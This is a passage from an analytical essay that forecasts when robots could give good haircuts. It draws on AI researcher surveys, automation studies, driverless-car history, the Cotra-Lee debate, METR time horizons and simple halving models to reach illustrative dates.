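| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns give the year by which respondents thought machines had a 50% chance of doing everything better and more cheaply than people. The dates from surveys up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in which the Hungarian outlet Portfolio covered the survey's fourth edition after AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Respondents to that edition had answered more than 18 months before it was published, when no one had yet seen π0.5, Gemini Robotics or Generalist's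 models.

The sample also misses some of the people who know most about robots. According to Portfolio, it probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because their employers publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts tried to limit this in 2023 by paying respondents $50 and, as Grace and colleagues explain, describing the topic only vaguely in its invitations. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), most groups responded at similar rates, but authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part.

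The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. The two methods should produce the same answer. In 2023, the date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. In 2016, the typical respondent expected machines to do either 28 or 16 of 32 specific tasks within ten years, depending on the method. Grace (2017) concluded that the guesses were "not super reliable" but better than nothing.

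The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years in the 2023 survey, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that some people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If so, the later date, for occupations, is closer to what AI researchers believe about work like barbering. But the occupation question followed questions about specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real jobs may have made respondents more cautious.

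### Laundry and LEGO

Two of the survey's tasks are almost purely manual. One is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The other is to assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, using robot hardware not designed for the purpose. Respondents estimated when each would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

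Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, lists the median dates from the first two surveys:

| Task | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Mid-2021 | 2027 | 5.5 years later |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year later |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | 14 years earlier |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 24 years earlier |
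| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 29 years earlier |

In 2023, respondents still gave machines better than even odds of being able to fold laundry and assemble LEGO within ten years. They expected machines to be able to wire a new house in about 2040.

The 2016 forecast that folding laundry would be feasible for robots by 2021 was too early. Physical Intelligence and Generalist have built robots that fold T-shirts reliably, but only years after that date. Shop assistants also fold jeans and jumpers, and neither company appears to have timed its robots against them, so the milestone hasn't clearly been met. 2027 now looks like a reasonable guess. The definition of "feasible" makes this hard to settle, because a laboratory could be a year away from succeeding without anyone outside knowing.

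Building LEGO sets is further off. A robot that places 99.9% of pieces correctly has only a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-piece set without a mistake, and "any set" includes much larger ones with string and stickers. A robot can remove a misplaced brick, though, while a bad haircut can't be undone. No robot appears to have shown that it can build any set it is given, so 2026 was probably too early as well. That is weak evidence against the respondents, since a median date means only even odds by then.

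Respondents also may not have thought much about these dates. In Alexander's list, 15 of the 32 medians from 2016 are exactly ten years after the survey, and 16 of those from 2022 are exactly five years after it. Respondents put laundry about five years away both times. Alexander compares this with Platt's law, an old joke that powerful AI is always thirty years away. People may choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and choose it again whenever someone asks. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the 2022 respondents expected AI to manage each task and whether it actually did.

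*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey of machine learning researchers. One group of 16 gave a median chance of 55% that AI could fold laundry within ten years, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 27% to 90%.

Between 2016 and 2022, respondents moved their forecasts for the mathematics earlier by decades, but moved those for both manual tasks later. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over the previous 18 months superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Moving every forecast earlier to correct for that would have made the 2016 laundry forecast worse.

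### Why barbers scored 80% and hairdressers 11%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the chance that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. The appendix gives 80% for barbers and 11% for hairdressers, hairstylists and cosmetologists.

Their estimates for both trades came from a statistical model, not a detailed study of either. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained the model to predict those labels from nine scores in O*NET, a US government database that describes what jobs require. The scores include finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The trained model gave every occupation a probability of being automatable.

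Frey and Osborne's model gave barbers an 80% chance of automation and hairdressers an 11% chance. O*NET scores the two jobs separately, and several modest differences in their scores can add up to a large difference in the estimate. Suppose hairdressers scored a little higher than barbers on five of the nine measures, and each difference halved the odds of automation. Five halvings would take the odds from 4 to 1 in favour (80%) to 8 to 1 against (about 11%). The actual model was more flexible than this, but it could separate similar jobs in the same way.

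Barbers do more short clipper cuts (steps 1 and 2 of the ladder), while hairdressers do more scissor work and colouring. But none of the nine scores measures whether a guard can rest on the scalp, so the model couldn't have taken this difference into account. Both jobs involve cutting hair beside someone's ears, so the gap of 69 percentage points between them is better evidence about the model than about the jobs.

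Frey and Osborne said automation might take "perhaps a decade or two", which means between 2023 and 2033. People still work as barbers and hairdressers. The reported Chinese kiosks are the nearest thing to an automated barber, and nobody has independently checked their haircuts. The estimate for barbers was therefore wrong for 2023 but could still prove right by 2033. The low probability given for hairdressers looks better so far, but it would look that way until hairdressing was automated.

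### Dishes, robot hands and promised home robots

In 2022, the AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet that AI would progress slowly, with no more than one of seven listed events happening before 2030. One event was a robot that can reliably wash dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a play-money prediction market, the robot must break nothing and take less than 120% of the average human time.

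This definition is much better than most because it limits both breakages and time, but it doesn't put a number on "reliably", which could decide the result. In January 2026, Figure announced Helix 02 with a video of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes without help. One successful video doesn't establish reliability, so the item remains open with a little over three years left. By September 2024, traders gave Barnett and Besiroglu a 1.9% chance of winning, but those odds are almost no evidence about the dishes item, because most of the other events were software milestones and any two of those would lose them the bet.

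Brooks has graded his own dated predictions every January since making them in 2018. He usually gives a year before which something won't happen. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. He also predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US home, including those with stairs and clutter. Neither prediction has clearly failed. Anyone can buy a hand with 22 joints, but whether it counts as dexterous depends on what it can do. Physical Intelligence's robots have worked in unfamiliar homes, but they move on wheels and can't climb stairs.

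A prediction that something won't happen before a given date can fail only if it happens early, so a pessimistic forecaster can look accurate for years. Brooks has been too pessimistic at least once. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

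Developers, by contrast, have been too optimistic. FoldiMate said in 2019 that it would ship a laundry-folding machine by the end of that year, but it closed without shipping one. In July 2024, Elon Musk said Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoid robots working in its own factories in 2025. In January 2026, he told investors that the factories weren't yet using them in any material way.

A company can also deliver a robot on time that doesn't do what buyers expect. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X took orders for a home humanoid that it planned to deliver in 2026, with remote operators guiding it through chores it couldn't do alone. Meeting that date would show that 1X can manufacture the robot, but not that the robot can do housework on its own.

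### Driverless cars as a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. Driverless cars are the most obvious reference class for robot barbers because both have to act safely around people who move unpredictably, and driverless cars have a long enough record to study.

In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. It took eight years: Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Elon Musk made a less accurate forecast in April 2019, when he predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first small service began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

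Driverless taxis have also spread slowly. By the end of 2025, five years after the Phoenix launch, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in five metropolitan areas. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has covered the industry for years, argues that the delay came from eliminating the last few failures. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he recalls that Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago. Nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which meant removing 99 of every 100 remaining failures.

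A robot barber faces the same problem, since a robot that makes 99.9% of its cuts correctly could still spoil a third of its haircuts. In other respects, haircutting looks easier to launch:

- A robot barber can stay in one room with known lighting.
- It works slowly and can usually stop by moving the blade away, while a car that stops suddenly may cause a crash.
- It can start with guarded clippers, which make most serious mistakes unlikely.

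But driving has two large advantages over haircutting. A car needs only steering, brakes and an accelerator, all of which worked before anyone automated them, whereas nobody has shown that a robot's hands can hold a section of hair as a barber does. Developers can also collect data from people using the same controls on ordinary journeys, but a barber's hands don't produce motor commands for a robot, as the San Jose recordings illustrate.

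The Phoenix launch is the right event to compare with a first good robot haircut, because the milestone requires only one working machine, not a national fleet. Remote staff can guide Waymo's cars in confusing situations, though, and a robot barber with similar help might not meet step 4, depending on whether its rule against attendants covers remote staff.

Lee's second case had even less to do with the technology. Six years before the conversation, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked and people found them useful. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He suspects some mixture of repairs, human labour and low margins. A clipper booth could easily work and be useful, yet still not become widespread.

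### How Cotra and Lee disagree about physical work

Lee's examples come from a debate in Asterisk magazine with Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures AI capabilities. They were forecasting when "self-sufficient AI" would arrive, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

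Neither forecast converts directly into a date for robots that give good haircuts. Machines that outlived humanity could be self-sufficient without ever learning to cut hair. Part of Cotra's probability also comes from a scenario in which a superintelligent system invents tiny self-copying machines and doesn't need ordinary robots. And a robot could give excellent haircuts decades before anyone automated a copper mine.

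Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids aren't yet useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, as it was for driverless cars. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. He points out that human hands have better touch and precision, and that a person can work for decades while a prototype may need repairs after a few days. Having a barber control a robot remotely could help show whether the body is also a problem.

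Lee and Cotra also disagree about how many robots self-sufficiency requires. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots, while Cotra talks about millions. If factories build 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year, they will have built about 10 million after ten years, 100 million during the fourteenth year and a billion during the seventeenth. The same growth therefore fits both Cotra's 10 years and Lee's 10 to 20, if the robots last and existing models are good enough to count toward these totals.

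Lee doesn't think they are. If scaling up takes 10 to 20 years and his median is 50 years, he must expect most of that time to pass before a suitable prototype exists. A robot barber doesn't need that prototype, because it can have fixed arms and special tools and doesn't need to mine anything.

Lee's and Cotra's views lead to different expectations about when robots will reach each step of the ladder. Lee expects cheap specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job while a person handles the rest. For haircuts, that suggests clipper booths with attendants fairly early and a long wait for step 4. Cotra expects robots trained on many kinds of work to learn the harder physical tasks at around the same time, much as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. Steps 3 and 4 could then arrive close together, soon after robots become good at other household and shop work.

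Lee's pattern fits the past better, since factories and driverless taxis both began with specialised machines. Recent models that learn to do laundry, make coffee and fold boxes with the same network give some support to Cotra's pattern, but they still need preparation for each task.

### What crowds expect now

On 18 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that US employment would be 0.5% below its 2025 level in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Forecasters were mostly concerned about office work, but they also expected robots to begin replacing warehouse workers by 2035. Researchers who rate jobs by their exposure to language models usually put warehouse work among the safer ones.

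Those forecasts are about jobs, which depend on prices and laws as well as on what robots can do. Another Metaculus question is closer to a test of manual skill. It asks when the first general AI system will arrive, and according to Alexander, the system must assemble a LEGO set, answer expert questions and pass programming interviews. In Metaculus's July 2026 question list, the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032.

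The system has to meet every condition, so anyone who gives even odds for 2032 should give at least even odds that a robot will be able to assemble the set by then. That year is a few years later than the 2022 survey's date for LEGO, even though the survey question required a robot to assemble any set and the Metaculus question requires only one. But people may answer such a question by thinking about intelligence and barely considering the robot.

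Forecasters also tend to be too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI, including one about when they could buy a robot to do their laundry. On a question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and far apart that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence across all the questions. A forecaster who feels 90% sure that robot haircuts will arrive between two dates should probably move the first date earlier and the second later.

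## Turning measured trends into a date for the robot haircut

A forecaster can ask experts for a date or extend a measured trend. Muehlhauser reports that extending a trend usually works better. He relies on Mullins (2012), the most exhaustive check of old technology forecasts he had seen, in which quantitative trend analysis was typically more accurate than expert judgement or any other method.

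*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), from the same project, tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon clearly did. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods did best at predicting when. So a roboticist's confidence that robots will eventually cut hair probably deserves more trust than the same roboticist's date. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so there is no standard correction to apply.

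Some of the advantage may come from the questions people used each method for, since nobody assigned the methods at random. Forecasters can extrapolate population or fuel efficiency because governments have measured them for decades. They tend to ask experts about things nobody has measured, which are probably harder to predict. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a later attempt to learn from such records, including a follow-up study from the same researchers, and concludes that learning much from them is difficult. Many old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would advance "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

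Forecast accuracy also varies by field. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century, but the forecasts for computing and communications were more accurate than those for other fields. A robot haircut depends partly on computing and partly on mechanical hands and blades, so it's unclear which field's record applies.

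*Better forecasts*, a guide to forecasting methods from the consultancy TFI, points out that extrapolation goes wrong when the forces behind a trend change. A recent example comes from software. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. In early 2026, the best system had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one forecaster's guess of 24 hours, based on a suspicion that progress had sped up. A month later, the forecaster thought that guess was too low.

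A trend can also continue as expected and still give the wrong date if it measures the wrong thing. In 2009, Moravec estimated that a computer as powerful as a human brain would cost $1,000 within 20 to 30 years. Muehlhauser gives very little weight to forecasts of AI based on such trends. He noted in 2016 that computers had probably matched the power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build tiny robots that look after themselves outdoors and cooperate to build a home.

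### Which trends to watch

A trend is useful for dating the haircut if the haircut can't happen until the trend has moved far enough, and if people can see it moving beforehand. By that test, the best candidate is the intervention rate on work that involves a lot of contact, ideally with people. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines one version as

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{i,t}$$

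where $N$ is the number of attempts, $T$ is the number of time steps in each, and $m_{i,t}$ is 1 whenever the robot has stopped or is asking for help, and 0 otherwise. This is the average share of the time that the robot spends in that state. If a robot needs three one-minute rescues during a 45-minute haircut, $\rho$ is 6.7%. A single three-minute rescue gives the same figure but interrupts the attendant only once, so a shop would want to know the number of interruptions too.

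Many robots ask for help when their uncertainty passes a threshold, so a developer can lower the intervention rate by raising the threshold, without improving the robot. A useful record of intervention rates over time would therefore use a fixed threshold and include the success rate.

The published figures for human interventions don't form a trend. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of the state of robotics for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that DYNA Robotics' robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, while Loki Robotics' cleaning robots needed remote operators for many unusual situations during six months of work. Neither task involved handling a person, and the two are too different to show whether interventions are becoming rarer.

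Success with unfamiliar people and objects comes next, because every new customer has a head and hair that the robot has never handled. Rivière and Denain call this kind of transfer the main bottleneck in robotics and find that developers rarely demonstrate it. One exception is Physical Intelligence's robot, which folded 50 unfamiliar laundry items in a new home, although the company reported that success fell from 95% on T-shirts and shorts to 75% on harder items such as jeans. Shoelaces are closer to hair than laundry is, and Google DeepMind's robot laced shoes successfully 70% of the time in an easy arrangement after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% in a messy one after 3,000. A data series for haircuts would track success on customers who weren't in the training data, separately for straight, wavy and tightly curled hair.

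Speed relative to a human is easier to measure. Rivière and Denain find that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. In laundry, the range runs from about 1.7 times as long for napkins to about 20 times for an inside-out T-shirt. They don't consider speed the main obstacle, since a robot can work overnight or fold clothes while its owner is out. But a customer has to sit through a haircut. If a robot took 3 to 10 times as long as a barber, a 45-minute cut would take 2 hours 15 minutes to 7 hours 30 minutes.

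The fourth trend, hours of training data that include touch, matters less because cameras can sometimes replace touch and nobody knows how much data is needed. Generalist's totals are the closest thing to a series, with 270,000 hours in November 2025 and half a million in April 2026, but they count all recorded movement, whether or not a sensor measured force. The company had said it was adding 10,000 hours a week, and about 21 weeks at that rate accounts for nearly all of the increase. At the same rate, the next doubling would take nearly a year, so it would be a mistake to infer from these two totals that the data double every six months.

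The price and lifetime of robot hands rank fifth, since a robot barber may not need humanlike hands. Pei's survey gives a snapshot of prices. In her debate with Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra asks for trends, with one line on a graph showing how robot hands improve and another showing how fast factories make humanoids. She would also like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. Lee replies that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do a lot if people redesigned the things they handle, for example with bigger knobs. Builders of a robot barber can redesign the comb and scissors in the same way, though not the customer's hair.

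The money and engineers devoted to robot haircuts come last because they don't measure what any robot can do, though they could change every other trend, as DeepMind's investment did for Go. The public evidence consists of isolated events, such as a company fitting cameras to a San Jose barber, so a forecaster would have to build a time series from job adverts, patents and funding announcements. Haircuts also get little attention on forecasting sites. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a selection of 125 forecasts last updated in June 2026, includes robots that fold laundry and robots that make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but none that cut hair.

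All of these series need more trials than robotics papers usually run. *AutoIntervene* (2026), which describes a system that decides when a robot should ask for help, measured success over 25 unassisted attempts at each task. That is a reasonable number for comparing methods that often fail, but even if all 25 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot spoils fewer than 1% of haircuts would take 299 good haircuts in a row.

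### What software time horizons can and can't tell us

METR has the longest series of this kind, but it covers software tasks and may not carry over to robots. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other domains, but with different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

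If the horizon for robots grows as fast as the horizon for software, the robots' lower starting level may add only a few years to the forecast. Suppose the horizon for a robot's manual work is a hundredth of the horizon for software. Reaching software's current horizon would take 6.6 doublings, or less than four years at seven months each. But the growth rate may not carry over to robots, because software developers can copy a program and run a thousand tests at once, and a failed test does little harm.

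The reliability required adds a further delay. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human would take, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Then $\beta$ is about 0.86, and the 99% horizon is only about a two-hundredth of the 50% horizon. To complete 45-minute tasks 99% of the time, the system would need a 50% horizon of about 156 hours. Getting there from a 50% horizon of 45 minutes would take 7.7 doublings, or four and a half years at the software rate.

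That calculation extrapolates well beyond what METR has measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It does expect horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend.

An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks fail. On software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A robot that succeeded on half its customers might likewise succeed at every buzz cut and fail at every bob. Its builder could then open a business offering buzz cuts, which would be impossible if the failures were spread evenly across styles.

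How long a task a haircut is depends on how independent its cuts are. METR treats a thousand independent one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a 45-minute haircut made up of 400 independent cuts would be a task of about seven seconds done 400 times. Robots already have plenty of practice at tasks of about that length. *WorldOracle* (2026) gives a median recording length of 7 seconds for one public dataset, BridgeData V2, and 14.8 seconds for another, DROID, in which about 85% of recordings last no more than 30 seconds. But a barber matches each section to the last one and keeps the whole shape in mind, so the true length is somewhere between seven seconds and 45 minutes. It is probably nearer to seven seconds for a buzz cut and nearer to 45 minutes for a layered scissors cut.

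Haircuts also lack the features that make software tasks easy to score. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have automatic tests. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* shows that performance varies widely even among computer tasks. At the time, the best systems scored a little over 40% on a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about two minutes, yet they could quickly search texts so long that a person would need days. If horizons differ that much between kinds of computer work, a software horizon can't give the starting level for haircuts.

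### How long five halvings take

A simpler model follows the share of haircuts that have a visible, permanent mistake. If that share starts at $f_0$ and halves every $h$ years, then after $t$ years it is

$$f(t) = f_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose a robot makes one permanent mistake per 1,000 cuts and therefore spoils 33% of haircuts. Reducing that share to 1% takes about five halvings ($\log_2 33$). That is 2.5 years if the share halves every six months and 7.6 years if it halves every eighteen.

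| Flawed haircuts | Halvings | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% to 5% | 2.7 | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 33% to 1% | 5.0 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.6 years |
| 33% to 0.1% | 8.4 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

No one has measured the starting rate or the halving time for haircuts. The halving time matters more, because an error in it affects every halving. If the true starting rate is 66% instead of 33%, the robot needs only one more halving.

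Other tasks suggest a very wide range for the halving time. Generalist's previous model failed 36% of the time on a set of tasks, and GEN-1, about five months later, failed 1% of the time on the same set, so failures halved roughly once a month. Driverless cars suggest a much slower rate. If Waymo's software took ten years to get from handling 99% of cases to 99.99%, its failures halved about every 18 months. The 99.99% is a guess, because Lee gives no current figure. METR's software trend falls between the two. Its horizon doubles every seven months, which means, under the curve assumed above, that rare failures halve about every eight months.

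The driving estimate seems closer for a haircutting robot because it works near people's eyes and ears, while Generalist chose its own tasks, all involving objects that a robot can safely drop. But a haircutting team that started late could use general models and methods that didn't exist when Waymo was doing comparable work, so the early halvings may each take less than 18 months.

The model can fail both early and late in development. Early on, a robot may improve a lot without giving many more good haircuts. If it makes a permanent mistake in one snip in 100, it spoils 98% of haircuts, and halving its mistakes still leaves 87% spoiled. A company that counted only good haircuts might give up while its robot was improving quickly.

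Near the end, some of the remaining failures may be ones that training can't fix. Suppose 2% of haircuts go wrong because customers sneeze or jerk away, and the other 31% go wrong because of errors the robot can learn to avoid. After two halvings of the avoidable errors, the total is 9.8%, close to the 8.3% the simple model predicts. After five halvings, it is 3%, three times the target, and no further training will bring it below 2%. This floor is hard to see in early results, so builders should count the bad haircuts and record the cause of each.

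### When several things have to arrive

A robot that cuts anyone's hair without an attendant needs at least a way to hold hair in even sections, a control policy that works on unfamiliar customers, and permission to work unsupervised. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being in place by a certain year. The chance of having all three by then is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, if they are independent, and 50% if they always arrive together.

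A shared cause could make the three requirements partly correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that robot learning in general goes well. If it does, each requirement has an 80% chance of being met, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each is still 50% likely overall, but the chance of meeting all three is 26%. That seems a better guess than 12.5%, which assumes the requirements are independent, or 50%, which assumes they are perfectly correlated, because a better control policy can make up for a worse gripper, and good safety records from other robots would help haircut robots get permission to operate.

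The same assumptions move the date by years. Suppose the three requirements are independent, and each has a 50% chance of being met within eight years, with the same chance every year until it is met. The chance that all three have been met doesn't reach 50% until about year 18.

Lists like this can also make a milestone look too far off, because forecasters tend to forget substitutes. A robot might hold hair with a soft gripper or with a vacuum and clamp like Wighton's. If each method has an independent 50% chance of working by a given year, the chance that at least one works is 75%. Using that figure for the first requirement raises the chance of meeting every requirement, assuming they are independent, from 12.5% to about 19%.

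### Could AI do the research faster?

All the halving times above assume that people do most of the research. Cotra expects AI systems to become much better at learning new physical jobs from a few attempts. She thinks a capable system could learn an unfamiliar task by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. AI could also help before any testing on people, because writing a better hair simulator and designing a gripper on a computer mostly take programming and physics. If AI systems do most of that work, a small haircutting company could have the research capacity of a large laboratory.

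Lee objects that work in the physical world takes longer than software, because companies have to build factories and get regulatory approval. He also thinks AI systems may lack knowledge that skilled workers have never written down. For example, he thinks that if every chipmaking employee disappeared, restarting the factories could take decades, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Barbers' manual skill includes similar unwritten knowledge. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on such knowledge wherever doing so is profitable. Her answer is weaker for haircuts, because barbershops offer far less profit than chip factories.

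The time needed for building and testing could limit how much AI speeds up progress. Suppose each halving takes six months, with four months of software and design work and two months of building and testing. If AI makes the software and design work ten times faster, a halving takes 2.4 months, and five take about a year instead of two and a half. But if each halving takes 18 months, 12 of them for building and testing, the same speed-up shortens five halvings only from 7.5 years to 5.3.

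Testing also gets slower as robots improve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in flawed haircuts from 33% to 16.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs to test about 100 haircuts with each version of the robot. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 haircuts with each version. If each volunteer gets one haircut a month, finishing that larger test in two months would take about 2,300 volunteers, and more computing power wouldn't shorten the wait between haircuts. The company could learn more from fewer haircuts by counting near misses, such as cuts that were slightly off but repairable, and could use AI to check every cut for them.

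Lee's objection therefore applies mainly to the last few halvings and to robots that work without an attendant. It applies less to a first good scissors cut, which needs one working machine and no mass production. AI-led research could easily bring that first cut forward by years, especially if too few engineers are working on haircuts now.

### Illustrative dates for each step

The ranges below are illustrative. They combine the halving times of 6, 12 and 18 months with guesses about when a robot will first reach a one-third flaw rate on each kind of haircut. Steps 2 and 3 count as reached when at most 5% of haircuts have a visible, permanent mistake, and step 4 when at most 1% do. Step 4 also includes one, two or three years to get permission for unattended work. Step 1 doesn't use the halving model, because a guard prevents most permanent mistakes.

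| Step | First robot with a third flawed | Illustrative range | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One clipper length | Not used | 2027 to 2031 | 2028 |
| 2. Blended lengths | 2027, 2028 or 2031 | 2028 to 2035 | 2030 |
| 3. Scissors and comb, one style | 2028, 2030 or 2037 | 2029 to 2041 | 2032 |
| 4. Any ordinary request, no attendant | 2029, 2033 or 2045 | 2032 to 2055 | 2040 |

Each range is meant to have roughly an 80% chance of containing the date. The early end combines an early start with fast improvement, and the late end combines a late start with slow improvement. This makes the ranges wide, which is sensible because forecasters in Carlini's test were often overconfident.

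The closest public forecast is about another job that involves touching a person. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) asks about a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy without help. The median answer was July 2041, nine years after the site's date for a reliable general household robot. This only weakly supports a date around 2040 for step 4, because only 18 people had answered and the question requires the robot to be on sale to the public.

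An independent count of customers at a Chinese kiosk could settle the date for step 1 almost immediately. If 59 people in a row left with an even buzz cut, step 1 would already have been achieved, and the range for step 2 should move a year or two earlier. If the kiosks turn out not to exist, the range for step 1 should barely change, because Knoll's home-built machine may be nearly good enough.

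Step 2 depends most on how a robot handles heads it hasn't practised on. If a robot trained on some customers did equally well on new ones, 2028 would look more likely than 2030. If it had to be retrained for each new head shape, the middle date should move towards 2035.

The teleoperation test would tell us most about step 3. If a practised barber could give a good scissors cut in about an hour by controlling a robot remotely, we should move the middle date to about 2030. If several barbers failed even while holding the robot's own tools, the late 2030s would be a better guess.

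For step 4, it would be most useful to measure the same service twice, a year apart, on several thousand ordinary customers each time. This would give the first measured halving time for haircuts. If the share of flawed haircuts had fallen by three quarters and attendants were stepping in much less often, unattended haircuts could arrive in the early 2030s. If neither had changed much, a forecast of 2040 would be too early.
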